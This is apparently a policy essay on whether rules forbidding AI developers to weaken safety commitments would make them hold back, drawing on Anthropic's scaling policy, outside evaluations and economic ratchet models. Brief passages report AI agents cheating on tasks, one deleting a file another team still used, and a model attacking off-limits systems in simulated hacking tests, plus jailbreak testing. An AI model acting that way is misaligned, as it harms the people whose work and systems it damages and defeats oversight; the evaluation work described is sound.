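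Jurors who heard about the redesigned snowboard also awarded less. According to Chao's *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures*, average damages fell from $310,000 to $259,000, and the share of blame that jurors put on the snowboarder rose from 31 to 46 percent. On those averages, a winning snowboarder would collect about $140,000 instead of $214,000. That combined drop was statistically significant, though neither change quite was alone. Jurors may have thought better of a company that had fixed its product. The manufacturer's higher chance of losing and the smaller award roughly canceled out, so the redesign did not clearly cost it anything in court. Damages did not fall this way in the staircase case.

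These experiments measured jurors' reactions, but the rule is mainly meant to influence landlords and manufacturers. In 2000, Carver found a "vacuum" of hard evidence on whether it does. Harvard's teaching materials likewise say that neither supporters nor critics of the rule have data on whether it changes anyone's conduct. One way to find out would be to compare how often people make repairs after accidents in Rhode Island and in states that exclude the evidence. Landlords would make a better test than manufacturers, who mostly sell the same product in every state.

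## What AI developers' safety frameworks and AI laws show

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly write their own standards, in frontier safety frameworks, and can rewrite them. Water companies and carmakers have to meet standards that a regulator writes.

A company's safety framework usually names something dangerous that a future model might be able to do and describes the protections the company will have in place by then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds of this kind. A model might help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, or it might replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It might have enough access and independence to sabotage important work, most likely inside the company that built it. Or it might automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

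Anthropic calls its existing protections against basic weapons-making ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Separate models called classifiers screen conversations and block dangerous ones, and the company rewards outsiders who find ways around them. Security controls make the model harder to steal. For more capable models, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take itself and stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone.

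Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences. The procedure is the same whether a change makes the policy stricter or looser, and no regulator can veto a change.

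### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version "and a justification for that modification" within 30 days, so it can weaken its commitments if it publicly explains why. But the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so each added promise is another way to break the law. This gives developers a reason to promise less, though it doesn't discourage the safety work itself.

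New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's model, in which developers publish frameworks that they may revise. A similar Illinois law adds yearly independent audits from 2028, which should show outsiders more of what developers actually do.

The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. Signatories may change their frameworks if they record how and why, but they must keep them at least "state-of-the-art". The code defines "state-of-the-art" as going beyond best practice, and best practice as the methods that leading developers currently accept as best. The minimum therefore rises as the industry improves.

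Of these rules, this one comes closest to turning a developer's best result into its next requirement. If one company finds a better way to block dangerous requests and the others accept it as the best available, every signatory has to match it. The inventor may gain from this, as the refrigerator maker did when its rival could not copy the new method. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so each has a good deal of influence over what counts as best. A company that would find a higher standard expensive to meet has a reason not to demonstrate the method that would set it.

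A rule about frameworks also has to specify which document it covers. In announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says it addresses legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework so that the policy can stay focused on the gravest risks. A ban on weakening the legal document would leave Anthropic free to loosen the voluntary one, which contains most of the debated promises.

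### Promises that rise with performance

Some clauses in Anthropic's policy work like a ratchet. The company promises to maintain "equally or more robust measures over time" against basic weapons-making, a self-imposed non-regression rule. How strict the rule is depends on the starting point, and the same passage describes classifiers at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic used.

Suppose those first classifiers stopped 95 of every 100 attacks and the current ones stop 99. Anthropic could go back to stopping 96 without breaking its promise if the promise refers to the first version, but not if it refers to whatever is in place now. Under the second reading, a team that expected attackers to improve would have some reason not to advertise the 99.

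Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, describing its protections and the remaining dangers. It commits to either keep each protection it describes or report the change. This makes it awkward to drop a reported protection, though Anthropic could quietly drop one that no report mentions. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, saw this effect with an earlier report on the ASL-3 protections. When colleagues proposed a change, someone would often point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. He likes this because it discourages changes that add risk but doesn't forbid them.

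The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on. When Anthropic meets a goal, it sets a new one, which is a simple case of the ratchet principle. In April 2026, it replaced the goal of launching ambitious security research projects with more detailed goals for the same projects (Anthropic, 2026).

Another goal concerned jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its protections. Anthropic wanted an internal method that found them at least as well as everyone in its public reward program combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set the goal in February with a target date of January 1, 2027, and met it on October 6.

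People who feared that finishing early would bring a harder goal would be unlikely to finish almost three months early. But Anthropic chooses its own goals, and an early finish can also mean that the goal was easy. Karnofsky describes asking the people who would do the work whether each goal was achievable. They knew more about that than he did, just as Soviet factory managers knew more than the planners who invited them to propose their own targets. Anthropic said beforehand that it had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding, which is weak evidence against a padded schedule.

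Under a different clause, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it has strong evidence that the protection is much better than its own and could copy it at similar cost. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model until it has matched the protection. The clause does not penalize Anthropic for its own improvements, and if other companies adopted it, a developer could commit its rivals to trying to match an improvement by showing that it works. Karnofsky expects the policy's competitor clauses to have little effect, good or bad, because companies find it very hard to know what their rivals are doing.

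### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic used to make a stronger commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without protections that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a binary trigger that would require the company to stop training a model once it reached a certain threshold, unless the company could be certain of safety.

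Anthropic gives three reasons for abandoning this in version 3.0. One is that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.

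Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models became dangerous, but they had moved slowly. It thought that one company might be unable to provide the protections it had envisaged for the most capable models. It cites a report by the research organization RAND, which judged that nobody could yet defend a model against top-priority operations by the most capable hackers.

Anthropic says it could have kept the old promise by defining the higher levels of protection so that it would easily meet them, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. A company that was not allowed to loosen its promises openly would have had more reason to set such easy definitions.

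An executive gave *Time* a blunter reason, saying in remarks quoted by Semafor that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now calls its Roadmap goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared". If it misses one, it has to say so but doesn't have to stop work on a model.

### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky has worked full time at Anthropic since January 2025, mainly on this policy. His February 2026 post is the most detailed first-hand account of how the old version affected the people who applied it. He describes two things that are easy to confuse because both concern rules that respond to what a company reveals.

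Karnofsky writes that risk assessment at Anthropic came under "distortive pressures". The company's leaders thought that models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. As he understood the old policy, Anthropic would then have needed protection against state-backed hackers, which it could not build in time without pausing or slowing development. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore be extremely damaging to the company. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the protections were on track.

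This is a penalty for bad news, not the ratchet effect. A pilot who would lose their license for reporting chest pains has a reason to avoid the doctor, even if nobody raises the medical standard. Anthropic similarly risked being penalized for discovering that its model was dangerous, whereas the worker in the tire plant was worse off for showing that he was fast. The remedies differ too. A principal can reduce the pressure to hide bad news by reducing the penalty or letting an outsider do the tests. To stop an agent from hiding ability, the principal has to promise not to raise the target.

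The ratchet principle also appears in the post's discussion of regulation. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry, so it is much easier for them to require what developers already do than what nobody does. He hoped from the start that voluntary practices would become a "floor" for regulation. He now expects that if companies adopt more practices that reduce risk without slowing them down, laws can require more of those practices over time.

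Karnofsky counts this as a benefit, and it has already happened to some extent. Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a newer example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and a White House accord then advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

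So far, though, lawmakers have mostly made the practice of having a framework mandatory. Karnofsky says they have not come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections. A developer that improves its protections today therefore has little reason to expect a law to hold it to the new level soon.

He also does not describe anyone at Anthropic who held back a protection for fear that it would become compulsory. That is unsurprising, since Anthropic campaigns for regulation and might be pleased to see its own practices become law, which would force its rivals to adopt them too. His account is very little evidence of what a company that opposed regulation would do.

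Amodei describes a reward for showing good practice that resembles career concerns. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's description of his own strategy, but the mechanism is believable because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

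Karnofsky does describe Anthropic as cautious about promising outside reviews. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers models above the threshold for automating research and leaves out important information or, since April 2026, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic wanted to start regular reviews at once, but it did not want to be bound to them before it had experience with them and knew that suitable reviewers existed. It then had outsiders review parts of its reports before the policy required it, so it held back a promise without withholding performance.

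He also says that strict commitments got results, and that Anthropic would never have made its models so hard to jailbreak on weapons questions without something like the old policy. But he thinks the policy also drew security staff toward protecting the files that contain the models, perhaps at the expense of less glamorous defenses. The drinks salespeople in Chile similarly moved their effort toward whatever product earned the most credit.

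Karnofsky's post is weak evidence, and it comes from only one company. He pushed for the change for a year before Anthropic made it, he was explaining it to people likely to dislike it, and the pressure he describes is part of his case. An employee who wanted to keep the pause commitment might have remembered the same meetings differently. Karnofsky also says he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, so even if his account is accurate, it is evidence of a temptation to distort results, not that any were distorted.

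### What critics said

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky's argument tends to leave out this harm. People who choose an employer or support a company because of its commitments lose something when it drops those commitments, even if the new policy is better.

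In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the same critic, thezvi, argues against a ban on loosening rules, because a company that could never loosen its rules would have to keep them lax from the start. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially those a company makes just as a rule is about to apply. He expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading developer would modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore it.

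He was more positive about the Risk Reports, which he had doubted at first. By August 2026 he thought Anthropic was disclosing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. That fits Karnofsky's prediction that the company would find it easier to be honest once a bad finding no longer implied a pause.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was less satisfied with an earlier report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support this claim. Removing the penalty for bad news evidently did not immediately make the reasoning sound.

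### Looser, stricter or just different

Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026, and it has changed the rules in both directions.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full evaluations every six months instead of three | New threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | |
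| 3.0 (February 2026) | No commitment to pause | Regular Risk Reports and public goals |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | | The trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance | The company must disclose when it removes material from public reports |

A strict non-regression rule would have blocked every change in the middle column, including some that may have been improvements. Anthropic moved to six-month evaluations because the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of quality in testing. It had also just missed a three-month deadline by three days. Critics could reasonably see the move as a company giving itself more time, and both explanations may be correct.

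The threshold for automated research is even harder to classify. Anthropic treats it as met if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In the company's example, models normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, so doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold increase. Anthropic reworded the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it clarified that the threshold is not met if AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

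Anthropic's August Risk Report uses July 15 as its reference date, a week after that change took effect. The company wrote that leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR saw the private version of the report. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in that version and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. In Anthropic's illustration, a factor of 1.97 would mean about a 76-fold increase, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the line, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

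A company whose research keeps speeding up will pass through 1.97 on its way to 2, so a figure just under the limit can have an innocent explanation, even though it looks suspicious, as it did when students stopped at 28 or 29 envelopes. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under the old policy, as Karnofsky understood it, such a finding could have forced a pause. Anthropic made the finding nine months after dropping the commitment to pause, as one would expect if the commitment had discouraged bad news. This is weak evidence, though, because the models had improved a great deal in the meantime, METR was asking the same question in public, and a company about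 to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose its risks. Zinner also found no announcement of the finding outside the filing.

On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This seems to be more than its policy required. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to formalize them over time. Anthropic had kept the right to pause whenever it saw fit, even though in February it had dropped its promise to pause. If a non-regression rule covered companies' actions as well as their written policies, ending the pause might count as a breach.

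### Other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and both later gave themselves ways to loosen them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework says that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Amodei, has since suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

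Anthropic's old policy also had an escape clause of this kind. Karnofsky says that people overlooked it and came to see the policy as a promise the company could never revise. Such clauses could be a sign that companies promise less when they expect to be held to their promises, or they could be ordinary prudence, since nobody can predict next year's models. Accounts like Karnofsky's from inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind are hard to find, so it is difficult to tell whether staff there felt the same pressure over their risk assessments, or felt less because their companies had promised less.

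## Whether a non-regression rule would make AI developers hold back

No law yet forbids AI developers to weaken their safety commitments, so nobody can observe how they would respond to one. The argument that they would hold back comes from the theory of the ratchet effect and rests on four claims:

1. A developer knows more than outsiders about its safety capacity.
2. When a developer shows a good result, that result becomes its minimum.
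3. The minimum cannot fall.
4. Meeting the minimum in later years is costly.

If all four claims are true, a developer that could stop 99 attacks in 100 has a reason to show only 95, like the fast worker who makes 70 pieces. It also has a reason to put off building the better safeguard. Some of the claims are weaker than they look, and others depend on how lawmakers word the rule.

### What outsiders can measure

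Outsiders can already measure much of what a released model does. The security startup Gray Swan runs new models through 17 tests and publishes every result in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It keeps the test questions private so they stay out of the models' training data. In one test, single attempts to get help with biological weapons got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9 percent of the time and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 6.2 percent of the time.

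The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI records how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that this time rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, but that the testers still got past every system.

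These tests measure how well a model's safeguards work, but not how well the developer could have made them work. A developer that could halve its 6.2 percent failure rate and chooses not to looks the same as one that is doing its best. Comparing developers helps, because a regulator can ask why one company's safeguards fail twice as often as another's. The company may have a good reason, since a stricter filter may also refuse more honest users.

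Testers can also notice when a new model is worse than an old one. In simulated hacking exercises that AISI ran before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model attacked off-limits systems more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks to see what the model would attempt without them. It also switched off the safeguards for the hacking tests in its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so those tests measure how dangerous the models could be, not how well OpenAI protects the public from them. A regulator enforcing a non-regression rule would have to decide whether a worse model behind a better filter counts as a step back.

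Anthropic has let outsiders see more than its released models. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive access like an employee's. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say when they depended on something it could not show. A regulator reading the public version can learn METR's conclusions but cannot check them.

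METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain. If developers are equally unsure about their safety capacity, they have less to hide than the argument requires. The problem remains, because in Bhaskar's model the ratchet effect arises even when neither side knows at first how hard the job is.

The risk that people lose control of AI is the least understood. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims that outsiders could check. Companies report results on tests of good behavior, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. A developer doesn't know its exact safety capacity here, so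 it could hardly conceal it, but it could still conceal how little it had tried.

Private knowledge therefore gives a developer a modest advantage on safeguards it has released, and a larger one on safeguards it has built but not released and on what safeguards cost to run.

### Whether a good result becomes a requirement

A non-regression rule makes a developer's good results its new minimum only if the rule covers results. If the rule covers only written commitments, a company can exceed them without having to keep doing so. Lawmakers might still raise the minimum for the whole industry after seeing what one company can do, and Karnofsky expects them to find it much easier to require existing practices than new ones.

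Policymakers have so far rarely acted on what outside tests show. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* traces the public response to tests that government institutes, academics and other evaluators published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identifies 211 findings of a possible safety hazard in a particular model or company. Policymakers took up 40 of them, and only one case involved binding action. For 86 percent of 179 findings that met stricter criteria for significant risk, the company had not made public a specific and proportionate response.

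Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so. The findings were also bad news, and good news may spread differently, because a company can't call a safeguard impossible once a competitor is using it. Still, the figures suggest that a developer has little to fear today from a regulator who watches its results and raises requirements in response. A non-regression rule would change that by making the increase automatic.

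How demanding the minimum would be depends on whose performance sets it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 percent.

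A minimum at 54 percent would require every company, including the leader, to promise more. Each would then have reason to leave its best ideas out of its next version, because a good clause from one company would become an obligation for all of them. A minimum at the median would require nothing new from about half the companies. Stelling and colleagues see a benefit in the same mechanism, since a company that commits to a measure weakens its competitors' claims that the measure is impractical.

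Developers can also avoid being held to a minimum by making promises that nobody can measure. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development. A promise to consider something is almost impossible to break, so a rule against weakening written commitments would make such wording more attractive. The frameworks might then become vaguer even if the safety work stayed the same.

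### A target that can only rise

In Weitzman's model, a good result raises the target, but the target falls again if output falls. A non-regression rule keeps the target from falling.

Suppose the factory manager earns 6 rubles for each unit above the target, loses 6 for each unit below it, and discounts the future at 10 percent a year. The factory makes its original target of 100 units every year except one, when it makes 101. If the target moves halfway toward each year's output, the extra unit costs the manager 5 rubles in later years, after discounting, for a net gain of 1.

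Now suppose that the target rises to 101 and stays there. When the factory goes back to making 100, it falls short by one unit every year and loses 6 rubles every year. With a bonus of *b* and a discount rate of *r*, the extra unit earns *b* once and later costs

*b*/(1 + *r*) + *b*/(1 + *r*)² + *b*/(1 + *r*)³ + ... = *b*/*r*

Here that is 60 rubles, so the manager loses a net 54. The extra unit would pay only if *r* were above 1, meaning a ruble next year was worth less than 50 kopecks today.

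The factory could also keep making 101 units. It would then earn the 6 rubles once and nothing afterwards, because 101 units would only meet the target. That is worth the same as 55 kopecks a year forever, so the manager will do it only if they would accept less than that each year for the extra effort. The table shows what the extra unit is worth to the manager, before subtracting the effort.

| How the target moves each year | Unit made once | Unit made every year |
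|---|---|---|
| Halfway to last year's output, up or down | Gain of 1 ruble | 1 ruble a year |
| All the way to last year's output, up or down | Gain of 0.55 rubles | 0.55 rubles a year |
| Up to last year's output, never down | Loss of 54 rubles | 0.55 rubles a year |

A target that never falls is no worse than one that fully follows output up and down if an improvement lasts, but it is far worse if the improvement might not last. A developer trying a new safeguard has to worry that the improvement won't last.

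AI developers don't earn a fixed bonus for each extra attack they stop. If exceeding the minimum brings them little and falling short brings a fine or a scandal, the rule discourages them even more than it discourages the manager. If the fine is small and nobody notices the shortfall, the rule discourages them less.

The usual remedy for the ratchet effect, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, is for the regulator to commit not to use what it learns against the firm. A strict non-regression rule does the opposite by committing the regulator to use that information permanently.

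### What it costs to keep a safeguard

Some safeguards cost a lot to build but little to keep. A developer that has built one loses almost nothing by promising to keep it, so the rule would hardly discourage a developer from building one.

Other safeguards have ongoing costs. Karnofsky lists the work of maintaining Anthropic's classifiers. Staff had to run them inside the company's products, make them cheaper and faster, and deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. They also had to judge requests for exemptions and make sure that companies selling access to Anthropic's models ran the same filters. A developer that promised never to relax any of this would be taking on a permanent expense.

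Attackers also learn, so a filter that stops 99 of 100 attacks today might stop only 90 a year from now. If the rule sets the minimum at 99, the developer has to improve the filter just to comply, even though it has weakened nothing. If the rule only requires the developer to keep the same filter, it can comply while its customers become less safe.

### Delay without secrecy

A developer can have a reason to hold back even if it hides nothing. Suppose a new safeguard costs $1 million a year to run. In a trial year, it is worth $900,000 to the developer because it prevents some abuse and reassures some customers. The developer will learn from the trial whether the safeguard will be worth $1.5 million or $200,000 the following year, and both are equally likely.

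If the developer can drop the safeguard, it loses $100,000 in the trial year and then has an even chance of gaining $500,000. If the result is bad, it stops and loses nothing more. On average it gains $150,000, so it runs the trial.

If the developer has to keep the safeguard once it has started, the bad result costs it $800,000 in the second year. An even chance of gaining $500,000 or losing $800,000 loses $150,000 on average. Adding the $100,000 cost of the trial year, the developer expects to lose $250,000, so it never starts the trial.

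The developer would still refuse even if the regulator knew all of these figures. Like the monopolist in Puller's model, it declines to create a capability rather than concealing one it already has. Better outside testing would therefore not reduce this kind of delay.

The public may lose more than the developer. Suppose the safeguard also protects people outside the company, and this protection is worth $1 million a year, enough to make the safeguard worth keeping even after a bad result. Without the rule, the public gets $1 million from the trial year and, on average, $500,000 from the next. With the rule, the public gets nothing, because the developer doesn't run the trial. The rule helps more if the safeguard is already running when it takes effect, because the developer must then keep the safeguard and the public gets the full $1 million in the next year as well.

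The example also depends on the running cost. If the safeguard cost only $200,000 a year after the trial, the developer would never lose by keeping it, so the rule would not deter the developer.

Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025). Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he was still "pretty uncertain" whether such strong resistance to jailbreaks had been worth the effort. He had also seen many decisions about changing the classifiers or exempting customers from them.

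Under a strict rule, each of those changes might have been a violation, and a company that knew this in advance might have waited for clearer evidence of danger. But this is a guess, and the old policy pushed Anthropic to act early even though people thought it was nearly impossible to loosen.

### Reasons to show good safety work

Developers also gain from looking safe. Williams and colleagues write that customers, business partners and talented recruits may prefer a company they trust, that a company ahead of future rules has more say in how governments write them, and that a good record reduces the damage when something goes wrong.

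In the trial example, these advantages would not have to be large to make the trial worthwhile. If looking safe were worth another $125,000 a year, an eighth of what the safeguard costs, the developer would break even over the two years despite the rule.

The advantages are probably greatest for safeguards that protect the customer. Gray Swan also tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, in 25 scenarios with five runs of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company choosing an agent to work on its own files has good reason to care about that difference, and OpenAI has good reason to advertise it.

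Developers get less credit for a safeguard like a filter against biological weapons. Nearly all customers are harmless, so they notice the filter only when it blocks them by mistake, and the people it protects mostly aren't customers. A rule that made such a safeguard permanent would therefore be more likely to make a developer decide against adding it. These are also the safeguards that most supporters of a non-regression rule worry about.

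Lawsuits give developers another reason to use the safeguards they have. If a model helps someone cause harm and the developer had a working safeguard it chose not to use, the victims' lawyers will ask why. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 keeps evidence of some later repairs out of court, but it doesn't exclude evidence that the company could have prevented the first injury. Fear of lawsuits may also lead a company not to build the safeguard, or not to write down that it could.

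A developer that is already ahead may want its current performance to become the legal standard. If a regulator allowed agents to cheat in at most 5 percent of Gray Swan's runs, OpenAI could sell GPT-6.2 Astra unchanged, while Google would have to improve Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8 percent. This is the refrigerator maker's reason for wanting a tighter standard, and it applies only while competitors can't easily catch up. Karnofsky hoped for something similar in 2024, when he wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that commitments might start a "race to the top" in which developers competed on how well they limited risks.

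These motives have not stopped companies from weakening their promises. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. Williams and Freund report that some people trust Anthropic's promises less since it dropped the pause commitment, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Reputation is probably a stronger reason for developers to show a good safeguard than to keep an expensive one.

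### How the design of the rule changes the incentive

Lawmakers could write a rule that protects against backsliding but discourages new safeguards less. The table compares different rules by what the developer in the trial example would expect to gain from trying the safeguard and when it could drop the safeguard afterwards.

| Rule | Expected gain from trying | When the developer can drop the safeguard |
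|---|---|---|
| No rule | $150,000 | At any time |
| Whatever the developer does becomes its minimum | −$250,000 | Never |
| Minimum fixed until the next review | $150,000 if the trial ends before the review | At any time before the review |
| One-year trials exempt | $150,000 | At the end of the trial |
| One minimum for the industry | $150,000 unless the minimum comes to include the safeguard | While the minimum does not include it |
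| Only written commitments bind | $150,000 if the developer promises nothing | At any time, unless it has promised to keep it |
| Reversal allowed with published reasons, at a cost of $100,000 | $100,000 | At any time, for $100,000 |

A regulator could set the minimum for three years and promise not to raise it in the meantime, whatever developers achieve. In the factory example, a manager who started making the extra unit on the first day would earn the 6 rubles for three years instead of one. Those payments would be worth 25 percent of what the manager would earn from the unit if the target never changed, compared with 9 percent when the target catches up after a year.

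As with water companies, developers would have a reason to put off improvements as the next review approached. Between reviews, they could drop any safeguard that went beyond the minimum. Three years is also a long time in AI. A minimum set in early 2023 would have predated every frontier safety framework.

The regulator would have to keep its promise, even after an accident. In *Turning the Ratchet*, a principal with many agents keeps its promise because breaking it would stop the other agents from revealing anything. This incentive fails when the group is small and fixed, and only a few companies build the most capable models. But Ekmekci and his co-authors write that their assumption of a very large group also represents situations in which new information keeps arriving. A handful of developers who invent new safeguards every year are close to that situation, so a regulator that broke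 its promise might never hear about the next invention.

A time-limited exemption for trials completely solves the problem in the trial example, because the developer can find out what a safeguard is worth before deciding whether to keep it. But a company could keep a good safeguard on trial forever by ending each trial and starting another with a small change, so a limit on repeat trials would help. The regulator would also have to ignore the trial results, as courts ignore some repairs under Rule 407. Otherwise, a successful trial would still lead to a tougher standard. Ignoring the results would be hard if, for example, a filter had stopped nearly every attack.

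**An industry-wide minimum.** When one minimum applies to every company, each has less influence over it. Suppose the minimum equals the average result of 12 companies, the number Stelling and colleagues graded, and can never fall. With the manager's figures, if one company makes one extra unit once, the minimum rises by a twelfth of a unit forever. This costs the company 5 rubles instead of 60. It earned 6 rubles for the extra unit, so it comes out 1 ruble ahead.

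But the other 11 companies lose 5 rubles each, so the 12 together lose 54 and would gain by agreeing to hold back. Among the students who stuffed envelopes, a three-minute conversation brought back much of the slowdown, and AI developers have far longer to talk. Antitrust law forbids many such agreements, but with so few companies, an explicit agreement may not be necessary.

A common minimum stops companies from using competitors' weaker protections as an excuse to go below it. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organizations with frameworks compared their own risks with those of competitors' models, which could let them lower their protections when a competitor's are weaker. The researchers fear that a single careless company might then set off a general decline, or that protections might decline slowly, in steps too small for anyone to notice. If no company may go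 below the minimum, either decline has to stop there, though the leading companies could still weaken their protections to that level.

**Minimums based on written practice.** A rule could hold a developer to what it has promised or normally does, rather than to its best result. A company that promised to stop 95 attacks in 100 could then stop 99 for a few months and return to 95 without breaking the rule, though the public would lose the extra protection. Developers would also have a reason to promise little, and the vague wording of existing frameworks suggests that this would be easy. Regulators could limit this by requiring frameworks to cover certain subjects in measurable terms.

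**Reversal with published reasons.** California lets a developer change its framework if it explains why. In the trial example, the developer would still try the safeguard, but only if explaining a reversal, including any bad press, would cost it less than $300,000. It would keep a safeguard that was already running and had turned out badly if that cost was more than $800,000, just as it would under a strict ban.

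This rule constrains a company least when the company has little to fear from embarrassment. One critic, replying to Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes: "That's not how commitments work." The objection is fair if the company alone judges its reasons. An outside evaluator with access to the evidence could judge them too, although METR's experience suggests that the public might not see much of what the evaluator saw.

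Lawmakers could also forbid developers to remove safeguards that have been running for several years and that outsiders can test, give new safeguards a one-year trial, and require developers to publish their reasons for any other change. Developers would then have a reason to replace a safeguard shortly before it became permanent, so the regulator would have to decide whether a new safeguard is really the old one under another name.
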